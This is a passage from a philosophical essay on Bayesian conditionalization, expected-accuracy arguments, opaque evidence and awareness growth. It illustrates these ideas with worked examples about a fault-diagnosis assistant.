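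Neighbouring sets of three overlap, so the original theorem doesn't apply. Under Schoenfield's rule, the learner should conditionalize on having exactly that evidence. Only position n provides it, so the learner should become certain of n. That would be ideal for a learner that could do it. But a learner that plans to do it, and guesses as described, will be certain of a wrong position two times out of three. Its expected Brier penalty is 1.333, worse than the 0.917 it would get by ignoring the clock. If it plans instead to conditionalize on the three-position set, its expected penalty is 0.667, and Isaacs and Russell prove that no other plan does as well.

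The proof is Greaves and Wallace's again, with the learner's guesses as the cells. The learner ends up with the same credences every time it guesses t, so the best credences to plan for t are

$$f_t(s) = P(\text{the state is } s \mid \text{the learner guesses } t)$$

When the learner guesses t on the clock, the hand is equally likely to be at t − 1, t or t + 1. The formula therefore gives 1/3 to each position, as does conditionalizing on the three-position set.

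Unreliable learners should not always plan to conditionalize on their evidence, as another of Isaacs and Russell's cases shows. You are waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a similar-looking stranger. If it is your friend, you always recognize them. If it is a stranger, you can't tell, and you are equally likely to guess "friend" or "stranger". You can't infer from feeling unsure that the person is a stranger, because when they are, your sense of your own feelings is just as ambiguous.

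An externalist might say that seeing your friend gives you conclusive evidence, while seeing a stranger gives you no relevant evidence. The natural plan would then be to raise your credence in "friend" to 1 in the first case and keep it at 1/2 in the second. Here is how that plan compares with the best one.

| What happens | Probability | Credence in "friend", natural plan | Credence in "friend", best plan |
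|---|---|---|---|
| Friend arrives, you guess "friend" | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Stranger arrives, you guess "friend" | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Stranger arrives, you guess "stranger" | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

You will use the credences you planned for "friend" in the top two rows. These rows have a total probability of 3/4, and your friend is there with probability 1/2, so the best credence to plan is (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. You will use the credences you planned for "stranger" only in the bottom row, where the person is always a stranger, so the best plan there is to be certain of that. The expected penalty is 0.333 for this plan and 0.625 for the natural one. Keeping a credence of 1/2 throughout has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the natural plan is worse than not looking up.

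Oddly, the best plan prescribes less confidence in the case where you are better at recognizing the truth. It also moves the credence in "friend" from 1/2 to 2/3 without ruling anything out, so it doesn't amount to conditionalizing on any set of states. Isaacs and Russell prove that conditionalizing on a partition is the best plan only if the learner's guess always falls in the correct cell and states in the same cell produce each guess with the same probability.

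In engineering terms, this model is a classifier with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true state receives each label. Under the formula, when the classifier outputs a label, the system should adopt the probabilities of the true states given that label, not the probabilities that would be right if the label were always correct.

Any strictly proper scoring rule gives the same answer in the clock and café examples, but the choice of rule matters for a learner that can't reach the credences it aims at. In another example, news that your brother has won a music competition makes it 90% likely that he will get into his chosen school, but you care so much that you can only sustain credences of 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the Brier score for that single claim, going to 1 has an expected penalty of 0.1 and staying at 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, which is also strictly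 proper, the penalty for certainty in a falsehood is infinite, so you should stay at 0.5. A system that can only output "yes", "no" or "unsure" is in the same position, so its designer has to decide how heavily to penalize a confident error.

### Can conditionalization and accuracy be reconciled?

The clock example offers some support for externalists who want to keep both ordinary conditionalization and the accuracy standard. Following Schoenfield's rule gives the highest expected accuracy, but a learner that can't follow it reliably may do better by planning to conditionalize on the evidence itself.

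However, that depends on how unreliable the learner is. Suppose it guesses the hand's position correctly with probability x, and is otherwise off by one position, equally often in each direction. The plan to be certain has an expected penalty of 2(1 − x), while conditionalizing on the three-position set always has a penalty of 2/3. So the plan to be certain is better when x is above 2/3.

The same reasoning applies well beyond clocks. Suppose an infallible learner would do strictly better with Schoenfield's rule than with ordinary conditionalization, and its reliability then falls slightly while its other conditional credences stay fixed. The expected penalties of the two plans change continuously, so a learner that is reliable enough will still do better by conditionalizing on the proposition that it has this evidence and has identified it correctly than by ordinary conditionalization. Appealing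 to fallibility in general therefore doesn't remove the conflict between ordinary conditionalization and expected accuracy.

A fallible learner can still do better by planning to be less than certain. When x is 0.9, certainty has an expected penalty of 0.2, while giving 0.9 to the guessed position and 0.05 to each neighbour has an expected penalty of 0.185.

In response, Gallow keeps the accuracy standard but gives up ordinary conditionalization. He thinks externalists can't plausibly permit Salow's recipe for self-delusion, which conditionalization permits. In his approach, a learner has a disposition to respond to each possible piece of evidence, but a disposition can misfire, so that the learner responds to evidence it didn't receive. The best response to evidence E must therefore account for every way that response might come about. The resulting rule always has the martingale property,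 so no choice of experiment lets the learner expect a boost to a favoured belief. Zendejas Medina points out that the rule becomes Schoenfield's for a learner that is certain to carry out its plan correctly.

One worry about this kind of rule is that a learner can be mistaken about its own guess as well as its evidence. Isaacs and Russell reply that, in their model, the learner needn't have any opinion about the guess, which is a device for calculating which credences the learner will have in which states. This reply seems right for software. A program that stores a set of credences for each label doesn't need to form a belief about the label before using them, and engineers can count any noise between label and output among the errors.

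Zendejas Medina defends ordinary conditionalization by asking when a plan binds the person who made it. Suppose a poker player plans to raise if she has the best hand at the table. She does, but she can't see anyone else's cards. She isn't irrational if she doesn't raise, because she hasn't learned that the condition of her plan holds. Similarly, a learner that has learned E without learning L(E) should carry out its best plan for E and has no obligation to carry out its best plan for L(E).

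To evaluate a plan for E, he averages over all the states in which E is true, weighting them by the prior conditional on E. Because the accuracy measure is strictly proper, those conditional credences have the best expected accuracy. So the best plan for E is to conditionalize on E, whether or not the possible pieces of evidence form a partition.

In Monty Hall, if all you learn is that the car is not behind door 3, his argument supports credences of 1/2 for door 1 and 1/2 for door 2. Those credences come from an average that includes games in which the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2. You never use your credences for "not door 3" in those games, so those credences score worse in practice.

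Zendejas Medina would object that a learner should believe what its evidence supports, and that "it is raining" gives little support to "I have evidence about the weather", because the weather isn't strongly connected to what is in the learner's mind. He also says that his rule concerns ideal rationality and ignores the learner's cognitive limits. He may be right about evidential support. But a designer choosing what a system should output on receiving an input cares about the occasions when the system receives that input, and for that purpose the right averages are those used by Schoenfield and by Isaacs and Russell.

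### Inputs that nobody listed

An open-ended stream of inputs does not undermine the premises about accuracy and strict propriety, provided that the claims to be scored stay the same. A plan can also still depend only on the evidence, because a fixed program that uses no outside randomness produces the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same context.

Software has an advantage over the radio listener, because exactly one string of bytes arrives at a time and the program can log it. The possible strings up to a given length form a partition, which a designer can define without having seen any of them. The partition premise still breaks, because the theorem also needs a prior probability for each string under each possible cause, and for most strings nobody has one. A language model assigns a probability to every string, but nothing guarantees that those probabilities reflect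 how likely a worn bearing or a broken wire is to produce the text.

The execution premise also fails. A program runs its code as written, but the step from an input to an internal label is a guess in Isaacs and Russell's sense. Engineers can estimate error rates for familiar kinds of input, but those rates may not hold for other kinds.

An obvious repair is to add one more cell, "something else", that covers every input not on the list. The cells then form a partition by definition. If the new cell has positive probability, the theorem applies to it, so the repair works mathematically, but the resulting recommendation isn't very useful.

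Suppose an unlisted input arrives with probability 0.02 if the cause is A, 0.02 if it is B and 0.10 if it is C. Multiplying these by the priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives 0.01, 0.005 and 0.025. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625, which are the best credences in response to "something else". The assistant would suspect C whether it received a photograph of a scorched part A, a note in a language it can't read, or a blank message.

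The theorem shows only that this plan is the best of those that treat all unlisted inputs alike. Suppose the unlisted inputs are in fact reports of a burning smell, which only A produces, and of a rattle, which only B and C produce. When an unlisted input arrives, the single response has an expected penalty of 0.531, compared with 0.208 for a plan that distinguishes smells from rattles. But to work out that plan, someone would have to put smells and rattles on the list.

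The assistant also has to notice when an input belongs in the extra cell, which is hard because an unfamiliar input can pass for a familiar one, as the stranger passes for the friend. Suppose that 10% of inputs are unlisted, and that the assistant mistakes half of these for listed ones but never mistakes a listed input for an unlisted one. An input it takes to be listed then has a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, of being unlisted, and the best plan accounts for that. This calculation requires knowing the 10% and the half, and tests on known inputs can't establish either number for inputs the assistant has yet to meet.

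A new cell for evidence also doesn't add a new cause. If the fault is in the wiring, the assistant still has to divide its credence among A, B and C, unless it has a catch-all hypothesis. The probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10 describe a single learning situation. A designer who doesn't know how unlisted inputs will arise has many to consider, and a plan that maximizes expected accuracy in one may do badly in another.

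## Judging a rule without knowing what situation it will meet

A designer who releases the diagnostic assistant usually can't predict which inputs each fault will lead to. Mechanics in one shop might report every part they checked, while mechanics in another mention part C only if they strongly suspected it. The note "not C" is therefore different evidence about A and B in the two shops, and the assistant may have no way to tell which shop it is in.

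Philosophers have also worked on this problem. Schultheis's *Accurate Updating* discusses a "Bayesian Dilemma" for externalists about evidence, who seem forced to deny either that conditionalization is the rational update rule or that the rational rule maximizes expected accuracy. Schultheis thinks the usual argument for the dilemma relies on assumptions that externalists reject, but that the dilemma is still genuine.

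In *Bayes Is Back* (2025), Meehan and Zhang try to keep conditionalization and its connection with accuracy. They propose judging a rule by its total expected accuracy across all learning situations, including those with opaque evidence, as well as by its expected accuracy in each one. They show that conditionalization has the highest total of all the rules that satisfy a condition they call *global evidential constancy*.

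### Adding up over 64 situations

The simplest version of constancy requires a rule to give the same credences for the same evidence in every learning situation. Conditionalization meets this requirement, since after "not C" it gives credence 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B, whether the news came from a test or from the technician. Schoenfield's rule gives different credences in the two cases because the probability of learning "not C" differs between them.

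A small model shows why a constant rule can do no better than conditionalization. There are three possible causes, and the evidence is always true. If the cause is A, the assistant might learn "A", "A or B", "A or C", or the uninformative "A, B or C". There are also four possibilities if the cause is B and four if it is C. A learning situation specifies what the assistant would learn under each cause, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them. Cause A is paired with the evidence "A or B" in 16 of these, because there are still four options for what the assistant would learn under B and four under C. Every other pairing of a cause with a proposition that is true of it also occurs in 16 situations.

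Write σ(s) for what the assistant learns in state s of situation σ, and q<sub>E</sub> for the credences with which a constant rule answers E. The total expected inaccuracy is then

$$\sum_{\sigma}\sum_{s} p(s)\, I(q_{\sigma(s)}, s) \;=\; 16 \sum_{E} \sum_{s \in E} p(s)\, I(q_E, s)$$

The factor of 16 is the same for every pairing, so it doesn't affect which rule is best. As in Greaves and Wallace's proof, strict propriety makes the inner sum smallest when q<sub>E</sub> is p(· | E). For "not C", A has a total weight of 16 × 1/2 = 8 and B has 16 × 1/4 = 4, so the credences are 2/3 and 1/3. The derivation does not require the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition.

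Averaged over the 64 situations, the expected Brier penalty is 0.625 for ignoring the evidence, 0.385 for conditionalizing, and 0.110 for Schoenfield's rule. In 42 of the situations, each of the three causes leads to different evidence, so an assistant that knows its situation and recognizes what it has learned can work out the cause. It can do this even from the "uninformative" proposition if only one cause leads to it.

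So the constancy condition excludes a rule that would do much better. An externalist might defend the condition by saying that learners with the same prior and the same evidence should end up with the same credences. A designer has a more practical reason to accept it, which is that software can't respond differently to situations it can't tell apart. That reason no longer applies when the input contains some indication of where it came from. If the assistant can tell that a note came from the technician, the designer can let the assistant take that into account.

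Real systems will at best approximate conditionalization, and an approximation may not keep its advantage. Zhang's *Approximate Rationality and Ideal Rationality* (2024), whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, considers the worry that in opaque situations Bayesian norms may not be worth satisfying, let alone approximating, and finds two replies to it unsatisfactory. In the small model, at least, a rule that comes close to conditionalization has nearly the best total under the Brier score, because a constant rule's excess penalty for each E is proportional to its squared distance from the conditionalized credences. In any one situation, however, the approximation might do better or worse than exact conditionalization.

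### Why should every situation count equally?

Suppose the mechanics mostly inspect part C when the symptoms point towards B, so the assistant receives the (true) note "not C" with probability 0.3 if the cause is A and 0.9 if it is B. In the model, these probabilities are the combined weights of the situations in which each cause leads to "not C". Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.15 for A and 0.225 for B, so the best credences are 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. When the note arrives, these credences have an expected penalty of 0.48. Conditionalizing on "not C" gives 2/3 and 1/3, which has an expected penalty of 0.622 and favours A even though B is more likely.

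In general, let r(E | s) be the combined weight of the situations in which state s leads to evidence E, with all the weights summing to 1. The best constant response to E is

$$q_E(s) = \frac{p(s)\, r(E \mid s)}{\sum_{t \in E} p(t)\, r(E \mid t)}$$

This is Bayes' theorem applied to the arrival of the evidence, and in effect it is Schoenfield's rule for someone who is unsure of the situation. It agrees with ordinary conditionalization when, for each piece of evidence E, r(E | s) is the same for every state s in E, so that all the states compatible with E are equally likely to produce it. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*. Equal weights satisfy it, but a designer can meet it without them.

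The credences that equal weights produce depend on the list of possible evidence, even if a designer who knows nothing about the situation has no reason to favour any. Suppose the assistant can only ever learn "not B" or "not C". If the cause is B it must learn "not C", and if the cause is C it must learn "not B". Only A leaves a choice, so there are two situations instead of 64. A leads to "not C" in one of them, and B leads to it in both. When the assistant learns "not C", weighting the two situations equally gives 1/2 × 1 for A and 1/4 × 2 for B, so each gets a credence of 1/2, as in the technician's case. Indifference recovers conditionalization only if the designer also counts situations in which the assistant learns things that no mechanic would ever write.

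The model also assumes that the evidence is true, which matters even more than the weights. Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, argues that philosophers and scientists are better served by a version of conditionalization that allows the conditioning proposition to be false. A repair shop certainly produces some false notes. If any of the seven non-empty propositions can arrive whatever the cause, there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 situations, and each pairing of a cause with a proposition, true or false, occurs in 49 of them. The total for each E then covers all three causes, and the prior minimizes it, so with equal weights the best constant rule is to keep the prior whatever evidence arrives.

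That makes sense, because evidence that is as likely to arrive when false as when true gives the assistant no reason to change its credences. If the note "not C" is instead three times as likely under each of the other causes as under C, the best credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Richardson's method gave the same credences for a note with a trust of 0.6. A designer who wants the assistant to learn from fallible notes therefore needs some view about how often they are right.

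Counting situations also gets harder as the model grows. With n states, the evidence is true in 2<sup>n(n−1)</sup> situations, which is about 10<sup>27</sup> for ten states. This is not a problem, because only the ratios matter and nobody has to list the situations. But with infinitely many situations, the totals can be infinite for every rule, and then they no longer rank the rules. An equally weighted average can't simply replace the total, because no ordinary probability distribution gives the same positive probability to each of infinitely many situations.

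Even with three causes, there are infinitely many possible situations if the learning process involves chance, as it did when the technician flipped a coin. Each cause then has a chance of producing each of its four propositions, and those chances can take any value. If a designer spreads probability uniformly over them, each proposition has an average chance of 1/4, and conditionalization is again the best constant rule. But under a different distribution over the same chances, a different constant rule can be best. In practice, it seems better to ask directly whether, say, mechanics are as likely to write "not C" when the fault is A as when it is B than to count situations. For familiar notes, the shop may be able to check this in its records.

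### Plans and dispositions

Horowitz's case against planning to conditionalize assumes that people judge a plan in advance, from the planner's point of view, by how well it turns out when someone carries it out. It also assumes that a plan for forming beliefs turns out well to the extent that the resulting beliefs are accurate.

Suppose you are planning what to believe if you learn E. Horowitz argues that these assumptions take you away from conditionalization in three steps.

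1. You will carry out the plan only if you learn E. You should therefore evaluate it on the supposition that you learn E, which is more specific than the supposition that E is true. This step yields Schoenfield's rule.
2. Carrying out the plan also involves coming to have the credence it prescribes, so you should suppose that too.
3. If the plan is a rational one, you can also suppose that the credence is a rational response to E.

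Horowitz buys a salamander to match your belief, and this case shows what is wrong with the middle step. If you are neutral between red and spotted, she flips a coin, so a credence of 1/2 in each seems reasonable. That has a Brier penalty of 0.5 whichever she buys, while a plan to be certain of either one has a penalty of zero, because she then buys that one.

The last step causes trouble for a learner that has reason to doubt itself. If you only consider cases in which your response is rational, you will ignore any evidence that it isn't. In an example from the literature, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then notices that she is high enough for lack of oxygen to affect her reasoning. Schoenfield suggested in earlier work that we should judge a plan by what happens when someone *attempts* it. By that standard, the pilot should plan to suspend judgment about any calculation made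 at that altitude, even if hers was correct. Horowitz replies that this doesn't rescue conditionalization, because conditionalizing on the gauge readings and the altitude would leave the pilot confident that she has enough fuel.

Her own solution is to defend the disposition. She argues that we judge dispositions from outside, with some theoretical purpose in mind, so we needn't take into account everything a planner could foresee. In her example, Connie and Donnie both think that if Horowitz's new pet is a lizard, it is almost certainly green. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, and Donnie that it is blue. Donnie's disposition is bad by his own standards. A third person, Super-Connie, takes into account all the extra suppositions in the three steps above. She will be more accurate than Connie, but Horowitz thinks that we expect rational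 people to respond only to what they have learned.

This defence concerns whether conditionalizing is a rational response, not whether it gives the best results, and Horowitz says in a footnote that in many cases we do or should prefer Super-Connie's way of updating. Connie's only advantage over Donnie is coherence. Someone who began with the absurd view that lizards are nearly always blue would have just as good a disposition as Connie if learning "lizard" made him confident of "blue".

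A trained system is easier to describe in terms of dispositions than plans, because it never resolves to respond to an input in a certain way. *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance* (Rooyakkers, 2024) discusses a related way to extend arguments about plans to actions. If a "plan" is just a disposition, then anyone who fails to conditionalize had the wrong plan, and the usual arguments against the plan apply to the act. Rooyakkers finds this disappointing because it works only for learners whose dispositions fully determine their responses, and people aren't like that. A fixed program meets this condition if it uses no outside randomness. A language model comes close, since in principle its weights and context fix its probabilities, even if the software then picks words at random from them. So the argument works better for machines than for people, although it still needs a partition of possible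 evidence.

However, the designer chose that disposition in advance and for the sake of its results, which is how Horowitz says we judge plans. The designer therefore has a reason to act on the first of her steps and take account of how inputs reach the system. The second step requires more care. If the mechanics' records simply repeat the assistant's diagnoses, an assistant that always declares A with certainty has a perfect score against them. If A was really at fault in only half the repairs, its average penalty against the true causes is 1, compared with 0.625 for simply stating the prior. The designer can expose this by having someone inspect a sample of parts without seeing the diagnosis. (That wouldn't help with the salamander, where the prediction really does bring about its own truth. There the designer has to decide whether accuracy is all that the system is for.)

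An engineer who tests the assistant only with a working camera makes the mistake of the third step. In these tests, a smudged-lens warning can never improve the score, so a version that ignores it will look as good as one that heeds it.

### Only the worlds still open

A learner that planned to conditionalize isn't irrational merely because it does something else when the evidence comes in. Bas van Fraassen made this point about betting arguments for conditionalization. Rooyakkers looks for an argument about what the learner should actually do, whether or not it ever had a plan.

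An earlier attempt, due to Leitgeb and Pettigrew, tells a learner with evidence E to minimize

$$\sum_{s \in E} p(s)\, I(q, s)$$

where p is the prior and q the new credences. This is the same sum that appeared for each E in the 64 situations, and its minimum is again p(· | E). Here, though, the learner considers only the evidence it actually received. Dmitri Gallow objected that a sum over some of the possibilities isn't a genuine expectation, so the ordinary advice to maximize expected value doesn't support it.

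Restricting the sum to states in E changes the result. Suppose the assistant learns "not C" and picks the credences that rule out C and have the best expected Brier score by its *whole* prior. It ends up with 0.625 in A and 0.375 in B, because the Brier score favors sharing C's old credence equally between the other two. Gallow's solution was that learning E changes what the learner has reason to value. The learner still cares about accuracy in the states where E is true, but in every other state it assigns all credences the same constant value. Minimizing the restricted sum then gives the same credences as minimizing a genuine expectation.

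Rooyakkers combines this idea with *dominance*, which requires no averaging over states. One option strongly dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible state. The argument for conditionalizing has four premises:

1. Accuracy is the only thing with intrinsic epistemic value.
2. The measure of accuracy is strictly proper and continuous. It treats states outside E in Gallow's way, and the score for a learner's earlier and later credences together is the sum of the two scores.
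3. It is irrational to have credences that some alternative strongly dominates, provided that nothing dominates the alternative.
4. A pair of earlier and later credences avoids strong dominance on every such measure exactly when the later ones come from the earlier ones by conditionalization on E. This is the theorem, and it assumes that the earlier credences are coherent and gave E a probability above zero.

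For example, suppose the assistant starts with its usual prior and, on learning "not C", moves to 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B. An alternative starts with 0.56 in A, 0.14 in B and 0.30 in C, and conditionalizes to 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The table shows the Brier penalties before and after the evidence. It omits the constant penalty that both receive after the evidence if the cause is C.

| True cause | Assistant | Alternative |
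|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 + 0.020 = 0.395 | 0.303 + 0.080 = 0.383 |
| B | 0.875 + 1.620 = 2.495 | 1.143 + 1.280 = 2.423 |
| C | 0.875 | 0.823 |

The alternative has a lower penalty in every row, and because it conditionalizes, nothing strongly dominates it.

This comparison doesn't require a list of possible evidence. Once E has arrived, we can always form a partition from E and "not E". The proof of the theorem uses this to extend the two sets of credences to a plan for some partition that includes E, so existing results about plans apply.

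The same method also covers the loss of evidence, for which a plan is hard to define because the pieces of evidence a learner might forget overlap. Suppose the note "not C" drops out of the assistant's context. Rooyakkers argues that the assistant should adopt new credences that would return to the old ones if it relearned "not C". A must therefore still be twice as probable as B, but the rule does not determine the new credence in C.

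One objection to the argument is that the evidence may be opaque. In the technician's case, the argument still recommends 2/3 and 1/3. Rooyakkers sets this issue aside and considers the necessary corrections obvious. The natural correction is Schoenfield's, but it requires the earlier credences to already cover how the evidence arrives.

I find a different objection more serious: the alternative in the table wins partly because it had a different prior.

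The assistant can't change its prior once the evidence is in. With the prior fixed, no other later credences dominate 0.9 and 0.1, since any other division between A and B does worse in one of the two remaining states. So the theorem shows that the earlier and later credences fit together badly, but it gives a learner that no longer cares about its past accuracy no reason to conditionalize now. A designer can change both the prior and the update rule before release, but choosing them together is planning again, and the designer has to consider every input the system might receive.

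The argument is weakest when the evidence is entirely new to the learner. Rooyakkers applies the method to awareness growth and finds that if a learner merely becomes aware of new possibilities, its new credences must extend the old ones without altering them. Usually, though, it learns something at the same time. Someone who sees a tornado for the first time learns that tornadoes exist. They had no earlier opinion about that proposition, and nothing they had an opinion about entailed it. In such a case, if the accuracy measure adds up the scores for individual propositions, every coherent set of new credences that assigns certainty to the evidence avoids dominance. When the mechanic reports that only one supplier's parts are failing, the assistant could therefore move to any coherent credences in A, B and C without violating this standard.

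## Evidence that could not be stated beforehand

The mechanic's report that only one supplier's parts are failing requires awareness growth, because the assistant has to start distinguishing suppliers. The assistant also has to work out what the report means for A, B and C.

*How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) distinguishes two forms of awareness growth. In *refinement*, the learner splits a possibility it already had. The supplier report is an example, since it splits "A is the cause" into cases with this supplier's part and cases with another's. In *expansion*, the learner adds a possibility that none of the old ones covered, such as the wiring fault that nobody listed.

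### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known rule for awareness growth in 2013. Their *reverse Bayesianism* applies to a learner that becomes aware of something new and learns nothing else. For any two of the old possibilities X and Y, it requires

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(X)}{P_{\text{new}}(Y)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(X)}{P_{\text{old}}(Y)}$$

Suppose the assistant adds the wiring fault and gives it a credence of 0.2. A, B and C then share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions, so their credences become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Conditionalizing on "it isn't the wiring" restores their old credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so in that sense the rule reverses conditionalization. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 itself. If the assistant instead splits C into two variants, A, B and C still cover every possibility and keep their old credences, but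 the rule doesn't determine how to divide C's 1/4 between the variants.

Anna Mahtani gives a counterexample to a version of the rule that covers every proposition not built out of others. You are staying with your friend Bob, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord, so you have a credence of 1/2 in each of "Bob", "the landlord" and "a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their ratio of 1, they must still be equally probable, which leaves a credence of zero that the singer is the other tenant, and that can't be right.

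A defender can reply that the rule was meant only for the most specific possibilities, here Bob and the landlord. Their credences can keep the same ratio whatever credence the second tenant gets. Pettigrew has a counterexample to this narrower version too. You know nothing about your friend Jan's politics, so you give credence 1/3 each to her being liberal, centrist or conservative. You then discover that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still have no information about Jan, so you might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4. "Liberal" now has a credence of 1/2 and "conservative" has 1/4, although they began equal.

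One could object that ordoliberalism is a subcategory and shouldn't count the same as conservatism. Pettigrew answers that political categories, unlike species and genera, have no fixed levels, and that getting one's own position recognised at a higher level can be politically shrewd. But his example works only if the 1/3 came from ignorance. If a survey had found equal numbers of liberals, centrists and conservatives, learning a new way to subdivide the liberals would give no reason to think there were more liberals.

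For software, there is another reason to be wary of equal shares. If the assistant began with 1/3 each in A, B and C and reset to equal shares whenever its list grew, anyone could raise its credence in C by splitting C into variants. Two variants would raise it to 1/2 and four to 2/3, without any evidence about the machine.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object on different grounds. According to the essay *Open-minded updatelessness*, which summarises their case and Mahtani's, becoming aware of something may itself affect the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. In the repair shop, suppose A and B were equally likely until the assistant detected through a sensor that the casing was hot. Heat has probability 0.8 under A and 0.4 under B, so A is now twice as credible as B. A mechanic then remarks that a machine left in the sun gets hot whatever is wrong with it, which nobody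 had considered. If there is an even chance that this machine stood in the sun, heat has probability 0.9 under A and 0.7 under B, so A should now be only about 1.3 times as credible as B.

The rule can be defended by applying it to the credences the assistant had before it felt the heat. A and B were equal then and can stay equal, and the assistant can work through the evidence again with the corrected probabilities. This preserves the ratios, but only for a system that has kept its original prior and a record of its evidence. A weaker defence is that the mechanic's remark brought evidence as well as awareness, so ordinary updating explains the change. That is true of many real cases, but here the assistant need not have learned anything about where the machine stood. It has only realised that its old evidence was weaker than it thought.

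*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) shows that several established rules for predicting new kinds of object satisfy reverse Bayesianism. It also notes that Becker and colleagues studied the principle experimentally in 2022. A finding that people keep the ratios between their existing probabilities wouldn't show that a diagnostic system should do the same.

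### Extending the prior, then conditioning

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, considers learners that become more aware and learn something at the same time. His rule, *extended Bayesianism*, permits a posterior if the learner could have reached it in two steps:

1. Extend the prior to the new events, leaving every old event with its old credence.
2. Conditionalize the extended prior on the evidence.

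The learner need not actually have held the intermediate credences. It is enough that some suitable set of them exists.

In Piermont's example, a patient waiting for a diagnosis knows of three possible diseases, A, B and C, and gives them the same credences as the assistant, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then calls to say that new research has found two variants of C, called C1 and C2. C2 produces markers that would have shown up in the patient's tests, and none did, so he doesn't have C2. Before the call, the patient had no credence in "not C2" because he had never heard of C2.

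Suppose he splits C evenly, so that C1 and C2 get 1/8 each. Removing C2 leaves a total of 7/8. Dividing the remaining credences by 7/8 gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

The rule does not require an even split. If a share s of C's credence goes to C1, the new credences are 2/(3 + s) in A, 1/(3 + s) in B and s/(3 + s) in C1.

| Share of C given to C1 | A | B | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.645 | 0.323 | 0.032 |
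| 1/2 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 9/10 | 0.513 | 0.256 | 0.231 |

So the prior still constrains the patient's new credences considerably. A must stay twice as credible as B, and A's credence must end up between 1/2 and 2/3. If the doctor knows how common the two variants are, the patient can use that to choose a split, but otherwise he has to guess.

An auditor who can see a system's credences only before and after an update can check it without knowing the intermediate step. Piermont proves that, on a finite space, a posterior satisfies extended Bayesianism if it meets two conditions, provided that the prior did not already make the evidence impossible. Any old event with credence zero must keep it. And if the evidence rules out no part of an old event E, then for every other old event F that still has positive credence,

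$$\frac{P_{\text{old}}(E)}{P_{\text{old}}(F)} \le \frac{P_{\text{new}}(E)}{P_{\text{new}}(F)}$$

If the evidence rules out no part of an event, that event's probability may rise relative to the probabilities of other events but can't fall relative to them. If the patient's new probabilities were 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C1, he would fail this check, because A became less probable relative to B although the doctor's news ruled out no part of either.

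Piermont also states the condition in terms of bets. A preference between two bets may reverse only if the one that becomes less attractive has lost some possibility that the learner used to take seriously. If a patient would rather insure himself against "A or B" than against C before the call, he must still prefer that afterwards. But he may switch from insuring against C to insuring against A, because C has lost such a possibility. When the learner's awareness doesn't grow, the condition is equivalent to ordinary conditionalization.

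The check also works across a series of updates. Piermont shows that if a system's awareness grows several times and each update satisfies extended Bayesianism, one prior over the final, finest set of events accounts for the whole sequence. The auditor can therefore compare the first credences with the last even if the ones in between are missing. The comparison fails if the system ever accepted evidence it had considered impossible.

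### When the evidence cuts across everything

The doctor's call left A and B intact, but the mechanic's report about the supplier rules out the cases in A, B and C where the part came from someone else. The second condition constrains events that remain intact, and here there are none. Piermont's limiting result is that, if the evidence contains no event the learner could already describe, extended Bayesianism requires only that events with probability zero keep probability zero.

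An example shows how little that is. Someone who wants the assistant to end up with credences of 0.1 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.8 in C need only suppose that the supplier's parts are involved in 1/16 of A failures, 1/8 of B failures and every C failure. Multiplying these fractions by the old credences gives 1/32, 1/32 and 1/4, and dividing each product by their sum gives the desired credences. Superconditioning uses the same method, and Diaconis and Zabell's condition also applies here when the list of causes is infinite.

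Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift and thinks the freedom is appropriate, because the prior doesn't specify how the new matter relates to the old. That seems right, since it would be odd if a prior that didn't cover suppliers determined what to conclude about them. The result does show a designer which numbers are missing, namely the shares of A, B and C failures that involve this supplier's parts. The shop may be able to estimate these from its purchase and repair records after the report arrives. If the three shares turn out equal, the report should not change the credences.

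Extended Bayesianism is less useful for expansion, because Piermont keeps the whole set of states fixed and lets the learner see it in finer detail. The assistant's prior treats A, B and C as exhaustive, so it contains no event that could be split to yield the wiring fault.

### Do the arguments for conditionalization carry over?

The case for conditionalization rests on arguments about accuracy and betting. Pettigrew applied six of these arguments to awareness growth to see whether they could settle how beliefs should change there. The six form three pairs, each with one argument about accuracy and one about practical gain.

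| Argument for conditionalizing | Result for splitting | Result for adding |
|---|---|---|
| It is the plan with the best expected results | No constraint | No constraint |
| Any other plan, combined with the prior, is dominated or open to a sure loss | The prior must be a mixture of the possible posteriors | The same |
| Once the evidence is in, it gives the credences that the prior expects to do best | Keep all the old credences | No constraint |

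The top row covers Greaves and Wallace's argument and a similar one by Peter Brown about decisions. Both calculate a plan's expected value by working out which evidence the learner would receive in each possible state. The calculation can't begin here, because a state, as the old prior describes it, specifies whether C is the cause but not what the learner will later think of. One could fill the gap with any set of credences that extends the prior to cover future awareness, and the argument would then imply that the learner should keep all its old credences. Pettigrew replies that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the learner should still defer to extensions of its old prior.

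A learner also cannot plan how to respond to the thought of a second tenant, because making the plan requires thinking of one. Pettigrew suggests treating the plan as a disposition, which a learner can have without being aware of what would trigger it.

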